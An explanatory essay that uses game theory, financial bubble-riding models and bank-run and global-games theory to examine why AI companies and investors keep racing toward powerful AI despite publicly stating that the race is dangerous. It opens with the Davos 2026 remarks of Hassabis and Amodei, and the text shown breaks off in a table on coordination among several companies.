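# Why AI companies and investors join a race they believe is dangerous

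## The puzzle and the games used to explain it

In an AI race, each developer of artificial intelligence gains by advancing faster than its rivals, but the most capable system any of them has built creates a danger for all. Most of the competitors are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Investors pay for the computing, and governments, especially those of the United States and China, care which competitor leads. Heads of several of these companies say that the technology could end in catastrophe and that competition makes this more likely, yet they keep building it. Similarly, some investors think AI shares cost more than future earnings can justify, yet they keep the shares. Game theory and finance can be used to examine when such behavior is rational for each actor individually, even if all of them would do better by acting together.

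Two conversations at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026 illustrate the puzzle. In one, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed, at least on minimum standards.

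In the other conversation, Hassabis spoke with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human, in five to ten years, and said that an even slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei, who thought one to two years possible, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei that he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow down. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out.

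Later accounts of this exchange disagree about who said one line. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin*, their model of the AI race, with the exchange and credit Amodei with the words "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." They follow Shakeel Hashim's report in Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The Forum's transcript attributes the line to Hassabis, as do Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) and the version in Gee's (2026) *Letters #314/315*. Who said it matters little, since Amodei said elsewhere in the conversation that he wished for five to ten years. The context of his remark about agreements matters more, because he was talking about China and said nearly the opposite about a rival company.

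Hassabis has been fairly consistent on this point. Before the meeting, he told Semafor that slower progress "may be a good thing" (*Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). In July 2026 he proposed that the leading labs coordinate a slowdown if testing uncovered major risks, Semafor reported.

### Two games that differ in one number

Game theorists describe a situation like this by listing the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. A *best reply* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. A *dominant strategy* is a best reply to anything the others might do. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own, though the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

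Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose once between pausing and racing, without seeing the other's choice. If both pause, each gets 0. If both race, each gets −2, because the danger outweighs an even chance at the prize. A lab that pauses alone gets −3, because it loses the market and still lives with the danger its rival creates. In the first version of the game, a lab that races alone gets +1. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

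| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
| **A races** | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B pauses, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −3 by pausing. Racing is better by one point either way, so it is the dominant strategy for A, and the same holds for B. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because both race and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused. A promise from B to pause does not help, because A would race even if it were certain B would keep it.

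Now let racing alone pay −1 and leave everything else as it was.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B races, A still does best to race. But if B pauses, A now does best to pause too. The game has become a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both labs pause and a worse one in which both race. If the labs end up racing because neither trusts the other to pause, that is a *coordination failure*.

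Whether A should pause depends on the probability *p* that it gives to B pausing. If A pauses, its expected payoff is 0 × *p* − 3 × (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 3. If A races, its expected payoff is −1 × *p* − 2 × (1 − *p*), or *p* − 2. Pausing is better when 3*p* − 3 is greater than *p* − 2, which means *p* is greater than one half. A lab that thinks its rival is slightly more likely to race than to pause should therefore race too, even though it wants a joint pause and would keep to one.

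The threshold depends on the payoffs. If racing alone paid −0.25, the temptation to cheat on a pausing rival would nearly make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and A would have to be more than 80 percent confident that B would pause. A player exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so the game has another equilibrium in which each side chooses at random. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) uses a stag hunt whose random equilibrium is also at one half. In its simulations of a one-off game, most pairings of learning players settled on the stag, but pairs of the type labelled "AI" settled on the safe but poorer hare, even though the payoffs were the same.

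The two tables differ in whether the prize for a lone winner outweighs the danger to the winner itself. In reality, more danger would lower the other payoffs too, but changing a single number makes the effect easier to see. Fudenberg and Koh make the same distinction in their model. When risk is low relative to the profit from advancing, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does, and the problem is competition. When risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, and the problem is coordination.

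The remarks at Davos don't establish whether the speakers think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Hashim wrote that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so unilaterally, a description that fits a stag hunt equally well. Hassabis's answer to Chang also fits both games, since players in either one prefer a joint pause to a joint race and could sincerely advocate a pause. It would be more revealing to know what he would do if every rival had stopped and none could see whether he had. Amodei's word "enforceable" suggests a prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement needs penalties, rather than a stag hunt, where it needs only good reason to believe that the other side is complying. But he may have meant that compliance would be hard to check, in which case the word fits both games.

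### Time, danger and knowledge of others

The tables treat the race as a single choice, but real labs and investors decide again every month. Modeling these repeated decisions requires two more terms. *Discounting* means valuing a later gain less than the same gain today. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/0.05, or 20, today. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster or crash happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard rate of 5 percent a year gives a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years.

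If the disaster would end all income, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a constant hazard adds to the discount rate. With a discount rate and a yearly hazard of 5 percent each, an income of 1 a year is worth 20 without the hazard and 1/(0.05 + 0.05), or 10, with it, a loss of half. For an impatient owner who discounts at 20 percent, the values are 5 and 4, a loss of a fifth. Two actors can therefore agree on how likely a disaster is but disagree about whether to stop, because one cares mostly about the next few years.

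An actor's expectations of its rivals depend on what each knows about the others. A fact is *mutual knowledge* if everyone knows it. It is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose Anna and Ben plan to meet at a café, and Anna sends Ben a message that the café is closed and they should meet at the station. Once Ben reads it, the closure is mutual knowledge, but Anna cannot tell whether he has read it. If Ben replies "OK", Anna knows that he knows, but Ben cannot be sure that she has seen his reply. Each further message tells the recipient that the previous one was read, but its sender cannot be sure that it will be read in turn. If Anna had told Ben face to face, the closure would have been common knowledge at once. In practice, friends set out after a reply or two because people can act without being nearly certain, as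 the one-half threshold in the stag hunt also implies.

When Hassabis and Amodei spoke on the same stage, it became common knowledge between them that each had expressed a wish for more time. It remained unclear whether either would slow down if the other did, and that is hard to settle through talk alone. A lab that intends to race still gains if its rival pauses, because its payoff rises from −2 to −1 in the stag hunt and from −2 to +1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Even that lab therefore has a reason to sound willing to pause, and a rival that recognizes this will discount what it says.

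### Four candidate explanations

The simplest explanation for the labs' conduct is that racing is the dominant strategy, meaning that each lab does better by racing whatever its rivals do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that a lab that accelerates may capture the whole market if its competitors hold back, and that a lab that holds back becomes obsolete if they accelerate. The argument treats the danger as a harm that falls on everyone, but its weak point is that the lab is harmed too. The larger the lab's share of the expected harm it causes, the less attractive it is to race against rivals who have paused. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the same prisoner's dilemma as the central tenet of those who favor racing, then disputes it on the grounds that speed adds to the risks, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more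 likely to race. The last objection challenges more than the payoffs, because the tables hold the rival's choice fixed while a lab decides. If the lab's racing provokes the rival to race, comparing the payoffs within each column no longer describes the lab's real options.

A lack of trust would produce the same behavior even with different payoffs, if each lab were willing to hold back but not confident enough that the others would. Amodei's remarks suggest that Anthropic and Google DeepMind trust each other enough to hold back, while the United States and China trust each other far too little. He also considers pausing alone very risky. In a 2025 talk in Paris, which Gee also transcribed, he said that authoritarian countries could win if his side built too slowly, and that the risks of the technology itself could prevail if it built too fast.

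One explanation, borrowed from finance, is that participants expect to get out in time. An investor may know that a share is overpriced and hold it anyway, hoping to sell shortly before the crash. Economists call this riding a bubble. A lab could similarly race now and plan to stop just before its systems become too dangerous. Both can judge the danger correctly and still take part if they believe they will recognize the right moment to stop and be able to act on it. However, a lab that has stopped remains exposed to a disaster caused by somebody else, whereas an investor who has sold largely escapes the crash.

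The remaining possibility is that the speakers do not believe their warnings, or believe them less strongly than they appear to. The newsletter Nonzero observed that Hassabis's conditional support for a pause was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other players to agree. It nonetheless thought that he had long wanted international cooperation on AI, and judged Amodei sincere too, though in pursuit of Western superiority over China. An actor's private beliefs about the risk can change which game he is playing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which two players earn 2 each in a round if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely. Game theorists call this *Deadlock*. Both players prefer racing to mutual restraint, so there is nothing to coordinate. Over the whole contest, leaving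 risk aside, a player can expect 68 if both always act unsafely and 59 if both always act safely. When risk is included, the unsafe total falls below 59 only if the maximum risk built up by unsafe play exceeds about 13 percent. A company head who privately put the real risk below the corresponding threshold would have no reason to want a pause, even if he publicly supported one.

These explanations predict different behavior. If racing is the dominant strategy, reassurance about rivals should change nothing, and only penalties or a different prize will help. If labs race because they lack trust in each other, they should slow down when they can see others doing so. Companies and investors who are timing their exit should stay in despite knowing the danger, then try to leave before the rest. Insincerity about the danger should show in costly decisions, such as whether a company delays a profitable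 product when its own tests find a hazard.

Formal models can show which choices are rational under given payoffs and beliefs, but not whether real labs have those payoffs. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and can change one condition at a time, which makes causes easier to identify, but the participants play for small sums and face no real catastrophe. Market records show what informed people did with large amounts of money. They fit the timing explanation best and are less informative about disasters that also harm people who have already left the market. The companies' own conduct is the most direct evidence of their sincerity, but it rarely shows whether a lab races because it distrusts its rivals or because it would prefer to race whatever its rivals did, since no lab has had the chance to respond to a pause by all its rivals. Historical cases in which competitors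 held back together can show that restraint is possible and which arrangements accompanied it, but such cases are few, and the competitors seldom stood to gain as much from abandoning restraint as AI companies expect to gain.

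## Theory: how investors who know of a bubble keep holding it

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) formally models the idea that people stay in a dangerous market because they expect to get out in time. In the model, professional traders know that a share is overpriced and together have enough money to bring its price down, yet each does best by holding it a while longer. Many economists had thought this impossible. They accepted that some investors get carried away, but argued that better-informed traders would sell to them until the price returned to what the share was worth.

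### Why backward induction rules out bubbles

The *fundamental value* of a share is the value today of all the dividends it will pay. Suppose trading in the share ends on a date everyone knows. Anyone who buys on the last day has to keep the share, so no sensible buyer will pay more than its fundamental value. Buyers on the day before foresee this and won't pay more either, since they couldn't resell at a higher price. The same argument applies to each earlier day, so the price never rises above fundamental value. Game theorists call this reasoning from the end back to the beginning *backward induction*.

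If trading never ends, a bubble is possible under special conditions, such as when new generations of buyers keep arriving. But as the Chicago Fed's *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025) explains, traders who share the same information can sustain such a bubble only if it might last forever. If they all expected it to end by some date, the backward argument would start from that date. The review describes a test by Giglio and colleagues in Britain and Singapore, where people own some houses outright and hold others on leases that run for hundreds of years. Because leases end, an everlasting bubble should raise the price only of houses owned outright. The study found that the two kinds of houses cost the same, even during the boom of the mid-2000s. This is evidence against everlasting bubbles in housing, but it doesn't rule out bubbles that informed traders expect to end.

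A bubble that must end also cannot grow if everyone knows when it started. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of lecture notes on the model, Levin (2006) considers traders who all know when the price left fundamental value and how long the bubble can last. Each wants to sell just before the final date. But if they all do so, their selling brings the crash forward, and each would do better to sell slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the day the bubble began, so it never grows.

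A trader wants to sell just before the others do, but she needs them to sell too, because otherwise there is no crash to escape. With full information, this desire to be early leaves only one equilibrium, in which everyone sells at once. The stag hunt, where each player wants to do the same as the other, has two equilibria.

### The traders and what they know

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the share price starts at its fundamental value and grows at a rate *g*, which is higher than the safe interest rate *r*. At first, good news about new technologies, such as railways, electricity or the internet, justifies the growth. From some date *t*₀, fundamental value grows more slowly than the price, which continues to grow at *g*. Nobody sees this happen. The date is random and has a constant hazard rate λ, so if λ is 0.1 a year, *t*₀ arrives after ten years on average.

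"Behavioral" traders keep the price rising. They believe in a new era of permanently high growth and buy any shares others offer at the current price, up to a limit. Rational traders, who have held the share from the start, discover that its price has outgrown its value in equal numbers at each moment from *t*₀ onward, until all of them know. Abreu and Brunnermeier call this period the *awareness window*. If the window is six years long, a trader who learns of the bubble today can infer only that it began within the last six years, so she may be the first to know or the last.

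The bubble bursts when a critical fraction of the rational traders has sold, because the behavioral traders cannot buy any more. The price then falls immediately to fundamental value. If too few rational traders sell, the bubble still ends when it reaches a maximum size, for reasons not specified in the model. Limits on borrowing and short selling (betting on a fall by selling borrowed shares) prevent any single trader from bursting the bubble. The price does not react until the critical fraction has sold, so nobody can see how many others have sold before then.

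The model's results depend heavily on *a*, the time the critical share of traders takes to become aware of the bubble. If the awareness window is six years, *a* is two years when a third of the traders can burst the bubble and four years when it takes two-thirds.

Backward induction fails because the traders know the bubble's maximum age but not when it began, so they have no common date from which to count. At *t*₀ + *a*, a critical share of traders, enough to burst the bubble, know of it, but they don't know that there are enough of them. Each trader might have been the first to learn, so she can't be sure that a critical share knows until a further time *a* after she found out. A critical share of traders reaches that certainty at *t*₀ + 2*a*. They can't all be certain of one another's certainty until *t*₀ + 3*a*. Each further level takes another *a*, so the traders never reach common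 knowledge, just as the exchange of messages about the closed café never produced it.

### The rule for selling

Suppose a trader who knows of the bubble is deciding whether to sell now or a moment later. Let *h* be the hazard rate of the crash and β the share of the price that the crash would wipe out. Over a short time Δ, each dollar she keeps in the share earns about (*g* − *r*)Δ more than it would earn in the safe asset, provided that no crash comes. With probability *h*Δ the crash does come, and she loses β. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *h*β is smaller than *g* − *r*, which means:

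*h* < (*g* − *r*) / β

The investor should hold the share while the hazard rate is below a threshold and sell when it rises above it. The threshold is how much faster the price grows than the safe asset, divided by the fraction of the price lost in the crash. If the price grows 20 percent a year faster than the safe asset and a crash would take half of it, the threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4 a year, which is about a 3 percent chance of a crash within the next month. She can therefore hold a share that she is certain will collapse, because her decision depends on how likely the collapse is in the next moment, compared with what she would earn in that moment.

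Her hazard rate rises as she waits. If all traders wait equally long after learning of the bubble, it always bursts at the same age. She knows that it began no later than the day she learned of it, so she also knows the latest date on which it can burst. Each day without a crash rules out one of the earlier dates, and the remaining probability falls on a shorter period. When her turn to sell comes, that period has shrunk to exactly *a*. If she was the first to learn, the critical share will finish selling a time *a* after her, and if she was not, they will finish sooner. The hazard rate at that moment is:

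*h* = λ / (1 − e^(−λ*a*))

For small λ, this is slightly more than 1/*a*. If a crash must come at some unknown time in the next two years, its hazard rate is roughly 0.5 per year.

This hazard rate does not depend on how long the traders wait, but the size of the crash does. If everyone waits longer, the bubble grows larger, each trader has more to lose and the threshold for selling falls. If everyone waits only briefly, the potential loss is small and each has reason to stay longer. The two sides of the rule balance when the share of the price lost in the crash is:

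β* = (*g* − *r*) × (1 − e^(−λ*a*)) / λ

Abreu and Brunnermeier prove that this is the only equilibrium if each trader who sells believes everyone who learned about the bubble before her has sold too. The bubble is larger when it grows faster, when news of it spreads more slowly and when more traders must sell to burst it.

### A worked example

Converting the size of the bubble into a length of time requires an assumption about fundamental value, which we take to grow at the safe rate after *t*₀. A crash *s* years later then wipes out 1 − e^(−(*g* − *r*)*s*) of the price. We set excess growth (*g* − *r*) at 20 percent a year, λ at 0.1 a year, and the awareness window at six years. The last two rows of the table apply to a trader who learns of the bubble before it bursts, and exclude trading costs.

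| | *a* = 2 years | *a* = 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate at which traders sell | 0.55 a year | 0.30 a year |
| Share of the price lost in the crash | 36% | 66% |
| Age of the bubble when it bursts | 2.25 years | 5.4 years |
| Time each trader waits after learning | 3 months | 17 months |
| Her chance of selling before the crash | 88% | 69% |
| Her expected gain over selling at once | 0.3% | 3% |

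Doubling *a* from two years to four makes each trader wait more than five times as long and raises the price before the crash from 1.6 times fundamental value to almost three times. An expected gain from waiting of only about 3 percent is enough to keep traders in the larger bubble. The gain is that small because a 31 percent chance of losing much of the money nearly cancels the profit from selling later.

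An *a* of four years could also mean that 80 percent of the traders must sell to burst the bubble and that all of them learn of it within five years. Every rational trader would then know of the bubble for more than four months before it burst, though not all of them would know that the others knew.

When fundamental value grows at the safe rate, as it does here, traders ride the bubble only if excess growth is higher than λ. If excess growth were 10 percent a year, they would sell as soon as they learned of the bubble, and it would burst once the critical share of traders knew about it.

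Backward induction still shortens the time traders wait before selling. Suppose *a* is two years and the bubble cannot last longer than ten years. If nobody else ever sold, a trader would do best to wait 52 months after learning of the bubble. If everyone did that, the bubble would burst after about six years, and the best wait would be 23 months. Repeating the argument gives 9 months, then 4.4, then 3.3. The wait approaches three months rather than zero because each step makes the crash earlier and therefore smaller, so traders have less reason to hurry.

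In some markets the traders never burst the bubble. This happens when the hazard rate at which they would sell is no higher than the excess growth divided by the largest possible loss. Suppose that *a* is four years and the bubble can last at most five. Each trader sells about 14 months after learning of it, so after five years only those who learned in the first 3.8 years have sold, which is just short of the critical share. The bubble then reaches its maximum size and ends for other reasons, just as it would have if the informed traders had never sold. With the growth and arrival rates of the example, traders never burst the bubble if *a* is longer than about seven years, however large the bubble can become. The formulas imply that fast growth makes traders less likely to burst a bubble, because it rewards them for staying, although Levin's notes suggest the opposite.

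Rational traders profit from the behavioral traders who buy at inflated prices. A rational trader who sells too late loses only what the bubble had added to a share she already owned. Abreu and Brunnermeier therefore describe the lack of synchronization as "a blessing rather than a curse" for the rational traders. Unlike the two labs, these traders would not prefer to hold back together, because if they all learned the starting date at once, the bubble would never grow and they could not profit from it.

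### The cost of sitting out

So far, a trader who leaves early gives up only the extra growth of the price. Professional investors may also pay for leaving in other ways, for instance if clients withdraw their money from a fund that falls behind its competitors. Abreu and Brunnermeier cover this case in a footnote, where they change the threshold to (*g* − *r* − *k*)/β and describe *k* as a penalty for staying out of the market while the bubble grows. Read literally, the formula would make a penalty speed up selling. But the footnote adds the term containing *k* to the trader's payoff, so a penalty has to enter as a negative number. If *c* is the size of the penalty as a positive yearly cost, a trader should hold while:

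*h* < (*g* − *r* + *c*) / β

The penalty raises the threshold and prolongs the bubble. In the example with an *a* of two years, a penalty of 5 percent of the share price a year lengthens each trader's wait from three months to about a year. The bubble bursts after three years instead of two and a quarter, and the price falls by 45 percent instead of 36. The effect is large because the penalty does not change the hazard rate at which traders sell, so the bubble has to grow until the potential loss outweighs both the growth and the penalty.

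### Events that let traders leave together

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a public date does not help traders time their exits together. Their example is Friday, April 13, 2001, which traders ignore in equilibrium. If more than the critical share planned to sell that day, some of them would get only the price after the crash, so each would want to sell shortly before. For the same reason, a bubble cannot last if traders know when it started.

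By contrast, traders cannot sell ahead of an unforeseen event, because the chance of its happening at any given instant is zero, as Brunnermeier explains in lecture slides on the model. The event need not contain any news about the stock's value, as long as traders notice it and expect others to act on it. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that such events arrive at random, and that only traders who have known of the bubble for some minimum time look out for them. They then study the equilibrium in which everyone who notices an event sells immediately. If these traders make up the critical share, the bubble bursts at once.

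If too few traders sell in response to the event, the price holds. The sellers learn that the bubble must be younger than they had feared, since otherwise more traders would have noticed the event and sold. They all buy back in, including those who had sold before the event. Suppose that traders normally wait 16 months after learning of the bubble and start to look out for events after six. After a failed exit, they can hold the share for ten months without fear of a crash, unless another event occurs. A failed exit therefore strengthens the bubble for a time, but the bubble still bursts no later than it would have without any event.

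A sudden fall in the price can also serve as the signal, but traders who sell after the fall get the lower price and have to buy back at a higher one if the market recovers. Only those who have known of the bubble for a long time take that risk. If there are enough of them, a modest drop turns into a full crash. Otherwise, the price rebounds, and traders become more hesitant to sell at the next drop, especially if it comes soon afterward.

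The model does not determine which events traders will respond to. In another equilibrium they ignore all of them, and in others they respond to one kind of news but not to another. Abreu and Brunnermeier observe that American trade figures moved the stock market in the 1980s, while in the late 1990s investors ignored them and reacted to statements by Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve. Because there are so many possible signals, traders also have to coordinate on which one to use. The theory can explain why minor news might end a bubble, but it gives little help in predicting which news will.

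### Assumptions and later models

Abreu and Brunnermeier do not explain where the bubble comes from. They assume that behavioral traders exist and keep the price on a fixed path until the critical share has sold. Their result depends most on the fixed path. If each sale predictably lowered the price a little, traders could work out from the price how many others had sold and when the bubble had begun. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge this but expect random price movements to hide the sales and leave their main conclusions intact.

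Doblas-Madrid (2012), in *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, built a version that largely supports them. All its traders are rational, and their trades affect the price. They have growing amounts of money to invest, which pushes the price up, at first with good reason and then beyond fundamental value. Riding the bubble is optimal if it grows fast enough and the chance of selling before the crash is high enough. More random noise in prices raises that chance by making it harder to tell whether informed traders have begun to sell.

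An all-rational market also needs someone willing to buy an overpriced share. As the Chicago Fed explains, some of Doblas-Madrid's traders suddenly need cash and will sell at any price. A buyer cannot tell whether a seller needs cash or is well informed, and the chance of a bargain makes the risk reasonable. There are no behavioral traders to lose money to the rational ones, so rational traders who sell in time profit at the expense of those who do not. But Doblas-Madrid assumes that traders' funds grow quickly without explaining why, so some of the money behind the boom still comes from outside the model.

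In *Credit-Fuelled Bubbles* (Doblas-Madrid and Lansing, 2014), investors fund the bubble by borrowing against the shares they own, so a higher price lets them borrow more and bid the price higher still. When lenders accept larger loans relative to the value of the shares, the price grows faster and the bubble lasts longer. Higher interest rates or caps on lending shorten the bubble and can prevent it. Outsiders can therefore shrink this kind of bubble without first solving the investors' timing problem, because slower price growth gives each investor less reason to hold.

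More recent work loosens other assumptions. In *Optimal Bubble Riding* (2022), traders still arrive at different times, but they belong to a very large population whose trades affect the price. *Rational Expectations Fools' Bubbles* replaces the special trading rules of earlier versions with the standard assumption that the price adjusts until supply equals demand, and relies only on traders being uncertain about several things at once. *Finite Bubbles, Infinite Bubbles, and Crypto Assets* (Araujo and Doblas-Madrid, 2026) explicitly models dividends and the period after the crash to connect bubbles that must end with those that could last forever. Bubble riding thus depends on traders having different information and being unable to infer one another's plans from the price, but doesn't require irrational buyers or a price that doesn't respond to sales.

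The Chicago Fed describes another group of models, in which investors use other people's money and can pass on their losses. A fund manager who keeps part of the gains but bears little of the losses may buy an overpriced asset as a gamble, with no plan to sell before a crash. Such a bubble can exist even if everyone knows that the asset is overpriced. Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders bear their own losses, and in Doblas-Madrid and Lansing's model lenders can pursue borrowers until the debt is fully repaid, so investors in both models hold the asset because they hope to sell in time. In practice, the two motives can lead to the same purchases during a boom, but behavior should differ near the peak, when investors who are timing an exit try to sell and those gambling with other people's money have less reason to.

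In the model, traders who learn of the bubble are also certain that it exists, which real traders cannot be. Greenwood and colleagues, whose results the Chicago Fed summarizes, identified 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's share prices at least doubled within two years. In 21 cases, prices fell by 40 percent or more within the next two years. In the other 19, they rose by another 21 percent on average in the next year. Abreu and Brunnermeier expected uncertainty about whether a bubble exists to make bubbles last even longer, since traders who are unsure that a price is too high have less reason to sell. But this uncertainty also makes bubble riding harder to recognize, because an investor who stays in may simply think the price could be right.

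## Theory: bank runs and the confidence needed to hold back

A bank run is a closer match than a bubble for labs that would pause if they trusted their rivals to pause too, because depositors can lose their savings by failing to act together, while traders who ride a bubble profit from that failure. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) sets out the standard model, in which a sound bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to.

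### A bank with a hundred depositors

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) gives an example in which a hundred people have $1 each. They can invest it in projects that return $2 after two periods, but only the original $1 if stopped after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. A bank collects and invests the $100, and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Cautious savers prefer this to investing alone, because they get $1.28 instead of $1 if they need the money early.

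If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank stops $32 worth of projects to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, or $1.81 for each of the other 75. But every further early withdrawal leaves less for each person who waits. If a fraction *f* of all depositors withdraws early, each of the others gets 2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*) dollars, until the money runs out.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment for withdrawing early | Payment for waiting |
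|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.28 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $1.28 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 100 | $1.28 for the first 78, almost nothing for the rest | nothing |

A patient depositor, who does not need her money early, should wait unless she expects more than 56.25 percent of depositors to withdraw. If everyone runs, depositors get $1 each on average, and some get nothing, although each could have had a certain $1 by investing alone. All of them would prefer that nobody ran, but any who expect a run should join it. The 75 patient depositors are therefore in a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which they all wait and another in which they all run.

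A run starts only if expected withdrawals rise from 25 percent to more than 56 percent, so a small doubt is not enough. Diamond argues that the trigger must be something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story about the bank's troubles can cause a run even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect other readers to act on it. Diamond suggests that banks benefit from large lobbies because they keep lines off the street, where passersby may conclude that a run has begun. Lenders who must decide whether to renew a borrower's short-term loans face the same problem, as foreign banks did in South Korea in 1997.

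### Two ways to stop a run

A bank can announce that it will stop paying out once a certain number of depositors have withdrawn. In the example, any limit from 25 to 56 works. However many people try to withdraw, enough money stays invested to pay more than $1.28 to those who wait. Waiting becomes the dominant strategy for everyone who doesn't need cash early, so no run starts and the bank never has to enforce the limit. But if the number of people who need cash early varies unpredictably, a limit low enough to prevent runs may also stop some of them from withdrawing.

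Deposit insurance avoids this problem by guaranteeing the promised payments however many people withdraw. A private insurer would need large reserves to make such a guarantee believable, but a government can rely on its power to tax. If depositors believe the guarantee, they have no reason to run, and in the simple version of the model the government never has to pay. Diamond and Dybvig think a binding guarantee works better than letting a central bank decide whether to lend, because depositors can run when they doubt the central bank will help, as they did in the 1930s. They warn that insurance can encourage banks to take more risk and would probably have to come with regulation.

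Both remedies protect people who hold back when others do not, so depositors no longer have to trust one another. In the first section's stag hunt between two labs, the equivalent would be to raise the payoff for pausing alone from −3 to above −2, which would make pausing the best choice whatever the rival did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same protection would not get both labs to pause, because each would still gain by racing if its rival paused.

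### How small private errors select one equilibrium

Diamond and Dybvig's model does not determine which equilibrium depositors will reach. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) found a way to settle such questions by assuming that players observe the payoffs with small errors, and they called these situations *global games*.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the method with an example of firms deciding whether to invest, and the same payoffs can describe two labs deciding whether to pause. Let θ measure the danger, scaled so that a lab gains θ by pausing instead of racing if its rival pauses, and θ − 1 if its rival races. If θ is below 0, a lab does better to race whatever its rival does. If θ is above 1, it does better to pause even if its rival races. Between 0 and 1, the labs are in a stag hunt, where each does better to match the other.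 If both know θ exactly, they could both pause or both race in equilibrium.

Now suppose each lab estimates θ from its own tests, with a small error, and the labs share little other information about it. A lab whose estimate is below 0 races. A lab whose estimate is exactly 0 knows its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher. The rival therefore races with probability at least one half, which makes pausing worse than racing by at least 0.5. So this lab races too, as does one whose estimate is slightly above 0. A lab whose estimate is slightly higher still must then expect its rival to race with probability at least one half, and the argument repeats.

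This reasoning stops at an estimate of 0.5, where the rival is as likely to pause as not, so the two choices are equally good. The same reasoning works downward from 1, where a lab would pause whatever its rival did, and shows that labs pause at every estimate above 0.5, which leaves only one equilibrium.

The argument holds however small the errors are. If θ is 0.4, two labs with almost perfect tests will both race, even though each knows that pausing together would be better and knows that the other knows it, because they lack common knowledge. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two strategies, vanishing errors lead to the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. When the players have the same payoffs, this is the equilibrium whose strategy does better against a rival who is equally likely to choose either strategy. In the first section's stag hunt, neither equilibrium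 is risk-dominant, because the threshold is exactly one half. If the payoff from racing alone were −0.25 instead of −1, labs with slightly imperfect information would race.

Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, applied the method to speculators who can break a fixed exchange rate if enough sell the currency. When the speculators have slightly different information, the outcome depends on the state of the economy and the cost of speculating, so economists can analyze how a policy would change it. In a later survey, they show that larger foreign reserves make an attack less likely by making each speculator less confident that the others will attack, even if the reserves would never decide the outcome of an actual attack.

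### The calculation for several companies

With more than two companies, the outcome depends on the marginal company, whose estimate of the danger is exactly at the point where companies switch from racing to pausing. It doesn't know how its error ranks among all the companies' errors, so it considers every number of others with higher estimates equally likely, from none to all of them. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved this for any number of players in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, assuming that the players' errors are independent and that no estimate of the danger is more likely than another beforehand.

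Morris and Shin apply the same rule to lenders deciding whether to renew their loans to a project. If a lender would recover 30 percent of her money by leaving, she should stay only if the project is at least 30 percent likely to survive. Since she considers every share of departing lenders equally likely, she stays if the project can survive the departure of more than 30 percent of them. If she would recover 60 percent, the project must be able to survive the departure of more than 60 percent. Better protection for lenders who leave makes each loan safer if the project fails, but it also makes failure more likely.

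In a race, suppose that safety requires all *n* companies to pause. Compared with racing, pausing gains a company *B* if all the others pause, and loses it *c* if any of them races. The marginal company gives a probability of 1/*n* to all the others pausing, so its expected gain from pausing is:

*B*/*n* − *c*(*n* − 1)/*n*

It pauses only if *B* is at least (*n* − 1)*c*.

| Companies | Chance the marginal company gives to all the others pausing | Gain needed for it to pause |
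|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | *c* |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2*c* |
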